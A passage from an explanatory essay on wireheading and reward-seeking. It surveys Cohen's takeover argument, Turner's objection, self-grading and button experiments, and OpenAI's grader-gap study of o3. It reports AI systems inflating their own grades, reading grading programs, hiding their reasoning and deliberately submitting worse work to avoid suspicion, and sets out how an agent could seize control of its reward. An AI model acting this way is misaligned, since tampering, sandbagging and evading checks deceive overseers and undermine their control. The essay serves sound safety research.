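This conclusion holds in a weaker form when the agent's estimates are inexact. If each estimate can be off by up to $\delta$, the box must be better by more than $2\delta$ to guarantee that the agent chooses it, which raises the threshold to $(1+2\delta)/(2-\bar r)$. With $\delta=0.05$ and a reward of ½ for honest work, the threshold rises from 67 to 73 percent. But if the reward for honest work is 0.95, the threshold is above 1, and the agent might leave the box alone even if it were certain that the box existed.

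The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the goal is a finished bridge, which takes ten steps to build, while three faked observations are enough to make it appear finished. Faking the bridge is worth at least $P/8$ and building it at most $1/1024$, so the agent uses the box if $P$ exceeds $1/128$, which is less than 1 percent. The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, so it has the box produce a constant sequence, which it can predict perfectly.

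Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and observations it wrote itself don't help it rule out hypotheses about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment and expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They present all these results as arguments, not theorems.

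The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to use the box to replace what they observe, so they can no longer see the world. The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward and still observes everything else, which becomes important when the environment can alter the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a case where the only possible alteration turns the agent into a simpleton that sets its own reward to 0. The optimal agent then receives a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code is intact, so even with control of its reward signal, it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

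### Two hypotheses that fit the same rewards

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to believe the box exists. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne explained how an agent could come to believe that it can control its reward in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen goes through the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

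In one thought experiment, a perfect gauge displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the state of the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The gauge removes the usual worry that the designers will reward the wrong thing, but two hypotheses still explain every reward the agent has received. Reward could equal the number on the gauge (the task) or the number the camera records (the signal).

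More training of the same kind cannot separate them, because the two numbers have always been equal. The designers might hold a false number in front of the camera and press a button to mark that reward as invalid, but the signal hypothesis then becomes "what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which is longer but still fits the data.

Cohen starts from an agent that chooses its actions to maximize reward, and adds six premises:

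1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests a hypothesis when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. Its prior does not overwhelmingly favour the task hypothesis over the signal hypothesis.
4. Experiments that separate the two are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of the signal.
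6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Premises 1 and 3 imply that the agent takes both hypotheses seriously, and premises 2 and 4 imply that it tests them. It can do this by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the task hypothesis, so the agent's best plan is then to control what the camera sees. People would object and switch the agent off, so it also has to stop them from interfering, which premises 5 and 6 imply it can do.

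An agent with a long enough horizon never has enough security. Raising its chance of permanent maximal reward from 99.9999 to 99.99999 percent is still an improvement, and Cohen suggests that the agent might build a defence against comets. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

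### Where a bounded agent leaves the argument

Whether an agent tests the signal hypothesis depends on its patience, given by the discount factor $\gamma$, and on its prior. Suppose honest work earns a reward of ½ per cycle, a test forfeits one cycle's reward, and an agent that finds the signal hypothesis true can then give itself a reward of 1 in every later cycle. If $p$ is the probability of the signal hypothesis, testing is worth $\gamma(1+p)/2$ and not testing is worth ½, so the agent tests when $p>1/\gamma-1$. Under a universal prior, $p$ depends on how many more bits it takes to write down the signal hypothesis than the task hypothesis.

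| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Probability needed for a test | Most extra bits at which the agent still tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no probability is enough | none |
| 0.9 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 6 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0001% | 19 |

Cohen expects premise 3 to fail in chess. "Reward comes from winning" is a short hypothesis. The rival signal hypothesis has to describe a planet, a computer that simulates the game and some way to get reward from that computer without winning. If this takes even a thousand extra bits, no realistic amount of patience makes a test worthwhile. But an agent whose work already requires a detailed model of cameras, computers and people can state the signal hypothesis in a few more bits, so the protection that a narrow task provides disappears as the task broadens.

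Control may also take time. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of ½ per cycle for honest work, even guaranteed permanent control isn't worthwhile if gaining it takes 69 cycles without reward. Short horizons therefore block the argument at two points, since both the test and the takeover would sacrifice too much reward. Cohen thinks that an agent concerned only with the next hour's reward would probably be safe, but adds that if it could break the clock in an hour and a half, so that the signal ending the hour never came, the designers would have to consider how long it takes to break a clock rather than to conquer the world.

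Designers can also remove the intervention itself. Cohen proposes sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it, limiting its actions to text on a screen, and counting only the rewards it receives before that person leaves. The agent could still manipulate the person in the room, but it would have no reason to plan for anything after the door opens. The pessimistic agent that Cohen designed with Hutter violates premise 2 instead, because it is also cautious about experimenting on its own reward.

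Cohen doubts that a somewhat weaker agent would attempt a smaller version of the same plan. People would shut it off as soon as it did anything that looked bad, so tampering would be a poor way to maximize long-term reward. This reasoning holds only if the agent can foresee the shutdown. An agent with a worse model of its developers could tamper anyway and lose its future reward when they shut it off.

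### Reward as the thing maximized

Limits on planning and knowledge leave the starting assumption alone, and the best-known objection is directed at it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Turner expects that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such agents, at least when it uses model-free policy gradients. These methods adjust a policy directly from the rewards it gets, without a model of the world to plan with. In their simplest form, the change to the network's parameters $\theta$ after an action $a$ is

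$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,G\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size and $G$ is the total reward that followed the action. The gradient points in the direction that makes $a$ more likely after the history $h$. Reward determines how far the parameters move in that direction. The policy need not contain any estimate of reward.

In a simple two-armed bandit, the left arm gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0. A network with no input, which outputs only a probability for each arm, learns to pull left 99.9 percent of the time. If training then stops and someone swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling left and gets almost no reward, because reward affects its choices only through training. Even if training continues, the network recovers slowly. Pulling left now gives $G=0$, which doesn't change the policy, and the network tries the right arm only about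 once in a thousand pulls.

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Suppose the robot later learns that pressing the button itself would produce the same update. By then, training has strengthened its computations for dealing with trash but none aimed at pressing the button. If the robot has come to care about clearing trash, it has a reason to avoid the button, because the update would train it to press the button instead of clearing trash. The chess player that refused to replace its utility function reasoned in the same way. The same drive to preserve its goals that leads an ideal reward maximizer to guard its control of the reward signal would lead this robot to refuse that control.

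Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, but few people pursue fitness itself. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the reward-maximizing policy don't show that real agents will pursue reward either, because they require the agent to try everything, including wireheading, and a real agent would not survive doing so.

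Cohen and Turner both start from the fact that training data cannot separate reward from whatever has always come with it. Cohen expects a capable agent to resolve this ambiguity by experiment, whereas Turner expects the policy to acquire some other goal before it can run the experiment, so the result would be irrelevant to that goal.

The conclusion that an ideal reward maximizer would wirehead does not hold for every policy that scores well in training. Two robots with identical training records may act differently when the button comes within reach, with one pressing it and the other leaving it alone. But Turner's argument does not establish that the robot will leave the button alone, because a policy that pursued reward would have scored just as well. Turner presents the view as provisional and expects many trained agents to value reward as a secondary motive. Turner also accepts that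 AIXI would wirehead, but denies that AIXI is the limit of any real system trained with rewards.

### Algorithms that do represent reward

Some working programs do predict reward and pick the action with the highest predicted reward. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* calls this direct optimization and gives AIXI and tree search as examples. In amortized optimization, a network learns to reproduce choices that worked before. Go programs such as AlphaGo combine the two. A network suggests moves, a search looks for the best one, and the network learns from the results of the search. Turner's objection does not apply to the search.

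Direct optimization is not sufficient for wireheading, however. A Go program's search considers only board positions, so it cannot represent a plan that involves the computer keeping the score. A planner with a much richer model might still have no incentive to wirehead. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines whether arbitrarily capable reinforcement learners would always find ways to bypass their intended objectives. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes one design that came out of this work, called current-RF optimization. The agent scores every plan with its present reward function, as the chess player did, so it gains nothing by replacing the function. But it might still feed the function a false picture from the camera.

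A model-free algorithm can also train a network that can infer where the reward is. In a modified bandit, the better arm pays 80 percent of the time, the worse arm pays 20 percent, and the arms trade places with a probability of 1 percent before each pull. If the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, enough training on such bandits with the same policy-gradient rule can produce a network that switches arms after a few failures, with no further change to its parameters. An ideal Bayesian player on a long winning run switches after three failures in a row, when the probability that it is pulling the worse arm has risen from about 1 percent to just over 50 percent.

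This network uses reward as evidence about what to do next, which the network without input could not do. So "model-free" describes the training algorithm and does not determine how the trained policy makes decisions. Collecting reward is the whole task in a bandit, so the network's behaviour there cannot show whether it would wirehead if collecting reward and doing the task required different actions.

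In the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano argued that a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world will get more reward by choosing what it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favour policies that choose this way. Lukas Finnveden added that even a slight advantage is enough if the agent can nearly always score better by considering what its human graders will like, because training then steadily pushes it to do so. On this view Turner's robot is a special case, because during training its trainer pressed the button exactly when the robot cleared trash.

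Wei Dai described how a push toward wireheading might begin. An agent that receives its reward as an input grows curious about the number, notices that its own behaviour affects it, and considers whether to try to increase it. Training then strengthens its tendency to decide to try. Quintin Pope objected that if the agent never decides to try, training has nothing to strengthen. Pope is partly right, since the update rule directly reinforces only actions the policy has taken. But as Oliver Sourbut pointed out, an untried action can become more likely as a side effect of what the network learns elsewhere, and developers work hard to make their algorithms explore. Steve Byrnes described the opposite possibility, in which an agent that already prefers the task deliberately avoids experiences that would change its preference.

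These disagreements are about algorithms. One can inspect a planner to see what it maximizes, and experiments on small systems can show whether a given training method produces reward-pursuing behaviour in a policy that did not start with it.

### Training on many tasks

A policy trained on a single task can do well by habit. Cohen considers an agent that plays a long series of different video games, fifty times each. Few habits carry over from one game to the next, so the agent has to find out early in each game what counts as success. It can do so only by treating some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. Cohen argues that the agent could interfere with the physical source of this observation. For a chatbot, the observation might be a user's remark that an answer was perfect. The danger is the same whether we say that such an agent wants reward or wants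 to hear certain words.

Turner had allowed that training on both mazes and sonnets could reinforce a habit of looking for reward, because that habit applies to both tasks. Such training reinforces maze-solving only in mazes. But Turner adds that it selects equally for agents that simply do each task, and that pretraining changes the starting point in ways the essay does not analyse. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about rewards and graders, so the thoughts about reward that Turner's trash robot lacked may be available when reinforcement learning begins.

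The argument from many tasks also extends to deployment. A policy that stays competent through many changes of task and setting must have learned something that carries over between them. If it learned to pursue reward, it would be odd for deployment, which is one more change, to replace that goal while leaving all the policy's skills intact. Cohen gives a similar answer to the comparison with evolution. Evolution is slow and acts only on real lives, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a reinforcement learner with a model of the world can train on simulated cases and correct a policy before the situation arises.

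However, reward is only one of the goals that might survive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares three agents. The first wants reward over a whole episode (the set of actions that share a reward), the second wants only the return credited to its current action, and the third wants developers to deploy it. When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, every action in it receives the same credit, so the first two agents behave identically in training. They would act differently if they had an opportunity to take control. Seizing power in a single action would be nearly impossible, so the second agent might be less dangerous. The argument from many tasks therefore supports a broad family of motives better than it supports AIXI's specific goal.

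### What depends on future training

Developers can change the reward as their agents learn to exploit it. A commenter on *Announcing AIXI Labs* argues that reward is a signal developers use to get the behaviour they want, and that the 2022 argument leaves this function out. The argument concerns agents for which reward never had to communicate anything, so it is unsurprising that they ignore what developers mean by it. People know that everything they see and hear passes through their sense organs, yet they still learn what others want. The commenter would rather model training as an assistance game, in which the agent tries to serve a person whose wishes it has to infer.

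According to the same comment, developers have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel, because this solves the signalling problem reasonably well. Episodes make the results easier to judge, and pretraining may help developers predict how a model will generalize. Developers would abandon these features only for something that still let them direct their systems. The commenter grants that this method may be replaced, but asks for a plausible sequence of agents in which each follows its developers' intentions better than the last until one suddenly ignores them.

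This reply is strongest where the developers can tell that the signal has stopped working. Redwood Research expects them to notice an agent that pursues reward on the current episode, because such an agent has little reason to give up reward now for reward later. But the obvious correction is to train against the evidence, which may produce an agent that distrusts the developers' tests or one that gives up reward to stay in use. A company racing its competitors might accept that risk rather than start again.

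Developers have also yet to choose how long episodes will be. An agent rewarded after building a single piece of software has little time to take control of anything, but if its whole deployment counts as one episode, a takeover could succeed in time to increase its reward. Commercial demand for agents that work unsupervised for long periods encourages long episodes, though developers could still reward such agents in short stages.

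Another safeguard is to penalize the agent for departing from the behaviour of a trusted base model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty is unreliable for an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. They consider today's systems too weak to show exactly this failure, but found evidence that it is relevant when they trained a language model. How reliable the safeguard is depends on how capable agents become and on whether developers adopt a different constraint.

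We cannot use theorems about AIXI to determine what developers will reward, for how long, or how they will respond to signs of tampering. Researchers can measure what current training produces, and for this purpose OpenAI defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about its grader's preferences change its behaviour.

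## Experiments on reward tampering in trained systems

The argument that idealized agents would wirehead assumes an agent that maximizes reward, and Turner objected that training need not produce one. Researchers have since begun to test this on trained systems. In an early experiment, Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", a label for the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. Models rarely tampered, and nobody had confirmed that they would do so under natural conditions.

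Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In the racing game CoastRunners, a trained agent kept driving its boat in a loop to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. The game counted the points correctly, so this was not wireheading, which requires interfering with the measurement itself. Reward hacking also differs from reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may never hack if it believes that its grader rewards honest work, and the CoastRunners agent hacked without having any beliefs about a grader.

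### Models that set their own reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed almost every obstacle to tampering. In their main condition, a language model answers a question, grades its own answer between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. The model can always get the maximum reward by giving itself a 1, without planning and without penalty.

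An ideal agent in this position would provably tamper. Suppose tampering always earns 1 and honest work earns at most $r<1$ per step on average. Tampering forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any policy can get, while an agent that begins with an honest step gets at most $r+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Tampering is therefore better by at least $1-r$. If honest work scores 0.2, the difference is 0.8, so even an agent with large errors in its value estimates would tamper. The difference doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so an agent that cares only about the next reward has just as much reason to tamper. By contrast, an agent that had to test whether it could fool a camera needed patience, because it had to give up a cycle's reward to run the test. The experiment thus tests an earlier assumption in Cohen's argument, that a system trained on reward will act to maximize it. It takes for granted the later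 premises that experimenting loses the agent little reward and that the agent can gain lasting control of the signal.

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method of the kind Turner's objection concerns. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples of one task. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. An external score measured accuracy, which for summaries meant overlap with a reference text. In the control condition, this score was the reward and the model did not grade itself. In a third condition, the model graded itself but the external score was still the reward. Comparing this third condition with the main one separates the effect of controlling the reward from the effect of self-grading.

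When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. With external grading, accuracy was about 0.20. The average grade exceeded accuracy by 0.92 when it set the reward and by 0.55 when the training ignored it. The model therefore overrated its summaries even when its grades did not affect the reward, and letting them set the reward added another 0.37. Part of that increase may come from worse summaries, since the measure subtracts accuracy. On arithmetic and film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, the grades were about right or too low when the training ignored them. Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20 even when the grade set the reward. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still learned to do the task, reaching an accuracy of 0.75.

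Llama's poor summaries are to be expected when the grade is the reward. A good summary then earns no more than a bad one with the same grade, so training provides almost no information about how to summarize. The grades could also have risen without the model wanting reward. The model already tended to give itself generous grades, and because high grades earned more than low ones, the update rule made high grades more likely. The agent in Turner's two-armed bandit example learns to pull the left arm in the same way. The experiment shows that training can produce an easy and immediate form of tampering, which Turner's argument allows. It can't distinguish a habit of writing high grades from the pursuit of reward, which would require telling the trained model that low grades now earn the reward and checking whether its grades fall.

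Africa and Ting conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate grades at this scale. They doubt this would be enough for a model that understood its situation, because such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether its developers deploy it. Larger models might also not inflate their grades, or might do so less obviously than by writing a 1.

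### A button that is hardly worth pressing

Tampering was the best policy for Africa and Ting's models. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a case where the best policy is to tamper once or twice and then do the task. In a small grid world called DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, minus a small deduction for each step.

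Metoyer added a second reward, modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step up to a maximum of 1, and falls when the agent does the corresponding action. The drive, $D$, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at $3\times0.5^2=0.75$. The reward at each step is the fall in drive, $D_t-D_{t+1}$, so the agent loses a little reward whenever its needs grow.

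The total reward from this signal over an episode cannot exceed $D_0=0.75$. Without discounting, the rewards over $T$ steps sum to $(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\cdots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T$, and the drive is never negative. Discounting cannot raise the total above this cap. Each drive between the first and the last is subtracted once and added back one step later, when it is discounted more, so its net contribution is never positive, and the last drive is only subtracted.

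In some runs Metoyer also gave the agent a button that resets all three needs to zero. This is wireheading, because the program computes the reward from the needs. The cap still applies, since the drive can be zero without the button. A press at the start of an episode gives the agent the full 0.75, but later presses add almost nothing. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing relieves them, ten steps after a press each need is 0.0625 and the drive is 0.012. The agent has lost 0.012 in reward over those ten steps, and another press only restores that amount.

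An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75 per episode, however often it presses the button. Metoyer compared this limit with the value of paths that reach the goal on 200 layouts of DoorKey. At the growth rates used with the button, the best such path with one or two presses was worth at least 1.46 on every layout, so every optimal policy on those layouts must solve the task. An exact calculation on a smaller grid gave the same result. On that grid, pressing the button added only 0.012 or 0.048 to the value of the best route, depending on how fast the needs grew.

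Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. They learned to solve DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it. The hunger signal helped as long as the agent could not produce it at will. In one DoorKey configuration, PPO succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, in all 20 when Metoyer added the signal, and in 1 when the agent also had the button.

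The agents collected 93 to 96 percent of the cap, but their behaviour stayed close to random and they did not press the button compulsively. An agent choosing evenly among its seven actions would press it on 14 percent of steps, and the trained agents pressed it on between 6 and 27 percent, depending on the configuration. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Metoyer therefore considers it too strong to say that PPO learns to tamper. PPO fails to learn the task, while the rate of pressing adjusts to how fast the needs grow.

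In DoorKey, tampering is mainly a danger with weak learners. The ideal argument suggests the opposite, since weaker agents lack the patience or the understanding to tamper. A strong optimizer takes its 0.75 at the first step, gains almost nothing from further presses and heads for the goal, but a weak learner does not learn to go there. Metoyer's untested explanation starts with an agent acting at random, which presses about 91 times in a full episode. This keeps its needs low and already earns most of the cap, so the agent has little left to learn from the signal except when to press. Reaching the goal pays much more, but a random agent seldom reaches it, and the effect of that reward on the policy may be lost among the many small rewards for pressing. The training logs are consistent with this explanation. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, usually early and by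 chance, but only 7 of the 77 that reached it and later failed had begun to learn the way there.

The experiment tests whether a conclusion about optimal policies holds for trained ones. A cap on reward removes the incentive to abandon the task, but Metoyer's PPO agents abandoned it anyway, so the conclusion fails for these trained policies. It may still hold for agents that are very nearly optimal, but these agents earned less than half of the return available to them.

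A small price on each press restored the task:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 per press would leave the task unsolved in most runs. A rough calculation suggests why it worked. At $\gamma=0.99$, pressing the button on one step in seven gives a total discounted penalty of about 14 times the penalty for a single press. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the total is 0.14, which leaves most of the 0.75 intact. With 0.1, the total is 1.4, which is more than the signal can ever provide. Learning was still slower than without the button.

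The hunger signal also caused reward hacking in runs without a button. When the needs grew quickly, many agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. At a growth rate of 1/30, 18 of 20 agents did this. The strategy scored poorly even on the reward it exploited, because the other two needs stayed close to their maximum. Agents that used it at a growth rate of 1/20 had an average discounted return of −0.94 over the episode.

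Metoyer checked the full-size grids for optimality only after the experiments were over. The check also assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, but the trained agent sees only a seven-by-seven area. The experiments used one learning algorithm, with few variations. Metoyer did not vary PPO's bonus for random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for policies this close to random.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

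The policies in these experiments could have behaved as they did without any concept of reward. To test whether a policy uses such a concept, researchers have to change its beliefs about the reward and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They mainly tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at several points during its reinforcement learning.

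In one trial, a model decided to side with users on the grounds that graders would reward it for doing so. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that when a model's behaviour depends on oversight, it is hard to observe how the model would behave under other circumstances, so the researchers have to instil false beliefs first. Telling the model what its grader wants is unreliable, because a capable model may take the remark for a test. Instead, they generated about 4,600 documents for each belief, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, written as if the belief were true. They then trained the model on these documents in the same way it had been trained on ordinary text. The documents describe what each party rewards or prefers but never how an AI responds, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

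A single false belief would leave the result ambiguous. A model that learns that its grader rewards double quotation marks in code might start using them because it infers that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learns that the grader $G$ prefers some feature $f$ while another authority $D$, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy's work shows the feature, the grader gap is

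$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Suppose a model uses double quotes 80 percent of the time when it believes the grader wants them and users don't, and 30 percent when it believes the reverse. Its grader gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap. When averaging over many tasks, the researchers compare log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent can't move much further.

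One check of the grader gap measurement used two models whose tendencies were partly known. Redwood Research had trained both on coding problems that counted as solved if the code passed automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. This training raised the grader gap on one feature of coding style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward hacking more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than test editing.

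Another check gave mixed results. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that version. Changes in the gap between authorities are better evidence than its absolute size, because the unmodified model already leaned towards the grader and differences between the sets of documents can favour one authority over another.

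### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at four points in a run that trained o3 for capability, before any safety training. They used three neutral features of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The grader gap rose between the first point and the last, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps between pairs of these other authorities changed much less. The rise was clear on short programming tasks, but on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

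The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model needs a certain editing tool to finish its work, but its supervisor grants the necessary permissions only if the model promises not to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that its grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

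| Point in training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Documents describing a grader that rewarded completion had little effect on the late model, which had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty made it keep its promise in nine cases out of ten. A task about falsifying records gave a similar result, with a small gap between the two conditions early in training and a large one late in training.

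These results bear on the premises about the agent's beliefs about its reward. Cohen's agent has to form the hypothesis that its reward comes from a signal and give it some weight. Late in training, o3 had a concept of its grader, could distinguish the grader from its developers, and often followed the grader when the two disagreed. The experiment did not test the premises about experimenting, because the model learned from documents what the grader rewarded, while Cohen's agent would have had to discover this by experiment. It also did not test the premises about taking control, because the tasks offered no way to gain lasting control of the reward.

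Some of the rise might come from better recall of the documents, since the late model mentioned their contents in its reasoning more often than the early one, even when it reasoned for the same length of time. When Højmark and colleagues counted only the answers in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still rose, but few answers from the early model qualified. Another possible cause they considered is that the late model associated coding more closely with graders than with users or leadership. The best test would set the grader against Python's official style guide, but they have not run it. All the evidence for a rise comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

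### Reasoning about graders

The reasoning that these models write before they answer provides another kind of evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who also worked on the grader-gap study, examined o3's reasoning during the same training run. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given, such as whether hidden tests will run later. Metagaming became more common as training went on, even in tasks where the model's reasoning did not get longer. Late in training, the model sometimes wrote that it wanted to maximize its final reward. Successful reward hacking nevertheless remained very rare in the training environments throughout this period.

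Metagaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may think about its grader and then disregard it, or act to please its grader without writing about it. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about graders in about 30 percent of cases but acted to please them in about 40 percent. They also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the instructions did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

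If a model doesn't mention graders, that is therefore weak evidence that it has stopped considering them. After o3's later training, metagaming on the task about falsifying records fell from 55 to 3 percent, and misbehaviour from 95 to under 1 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its old reasons. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62 to 58 percent.

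### Final goal, means or reflex

A large grader gap is not enough to tell why a model follows its grader. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, as AIXI values reward. Another might have a different goal and please the grader so that its developers don't retrain it. Both would switch to double quotes if they learned that the grader favored double quotes, and both would have the same gap. Højmark and colleagues therefore define reward-seeking to include both. The two models would behave differently once the grader no longer had any influence over them, because the second would have no reason to please it.

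Redwood Research expects developers to notice a model that simply wants reward by running experiments it calls "honest tests". These tests work only if the model believes them. The model that sided with users to please its graders treated a question about its loyalties as one more thing to be graded on, so its answer revealed nothing about what it ultimately wanted.

Some people who work with these models every day doubt that the models pursue reward at all. In their view, reinforcement learning leaves models with reflexes that earned reward in training and now appear where they serve no purpose. For example, a coding model may keep overstating its success after the user has objected. A model trying to please whoever judged its work would stop. This view easily explains the inflated grades and the agents that dropped and picked up their keys even when this lowered their reward.

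Habit explains the results with o3 less well. The preferences in the documents were invented, often arbitrary, and reversed between the two copies, so a fixed habit of using one kind of quotation mark could not have produced a large gap in the grader's favour. The model must have learned something more general, such as a tendency to find out what is being graded and supply it. One could still call this a reflex, but a reflex that depends on the model's beliefs functions much like a goal. Both descriptions may be right in different settings, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model might pursue its grader's approval on coding problems that resemble its training but show only leftover habits in ordinary conversation.

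The difference between a reflex and the pursuit of reward matters most when the usual way of earning reward stops working. A reflex would then fail, while a model that pursued reward would look for another way. There is some evidence that models do look for another way. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 searched for the grading program and read it, in up to a third of attempts on some tasks. They also cite a case from Anthropic in which Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This required Mythos to anticipate what a person checking might notice and adapt its plan. But it happened within a single task, and none of these experiments let a model give up reward now to control it later, which is the choice the argument about idealized agents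 depends on.

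## Power-seeking theorems for optimal and less than optimal agents

According to the wireheading argument, an agent that maximizes reward will seize control of its surroundings. A broader argument reaches a similar conclusion for agents with almost any goal, since an agent will usually do better if it stays switched on and has money, information and computers. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called these convergent instrumental goals and inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for optimal policies. Most of the later debate is about what the theorem implies for trained policies.

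### Counting reward functions

The theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment completely. The environment has finitely many states, each with a reward. In the main example, the agent starts at a junction where it can go left, go right or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. The room on the right has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The room on the left is similar, but the agent cannot stay in one of its states. In this theory, an option is a record of how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. If we rename the states, every option in the left room is also an option in the right room, but the right room has more options.

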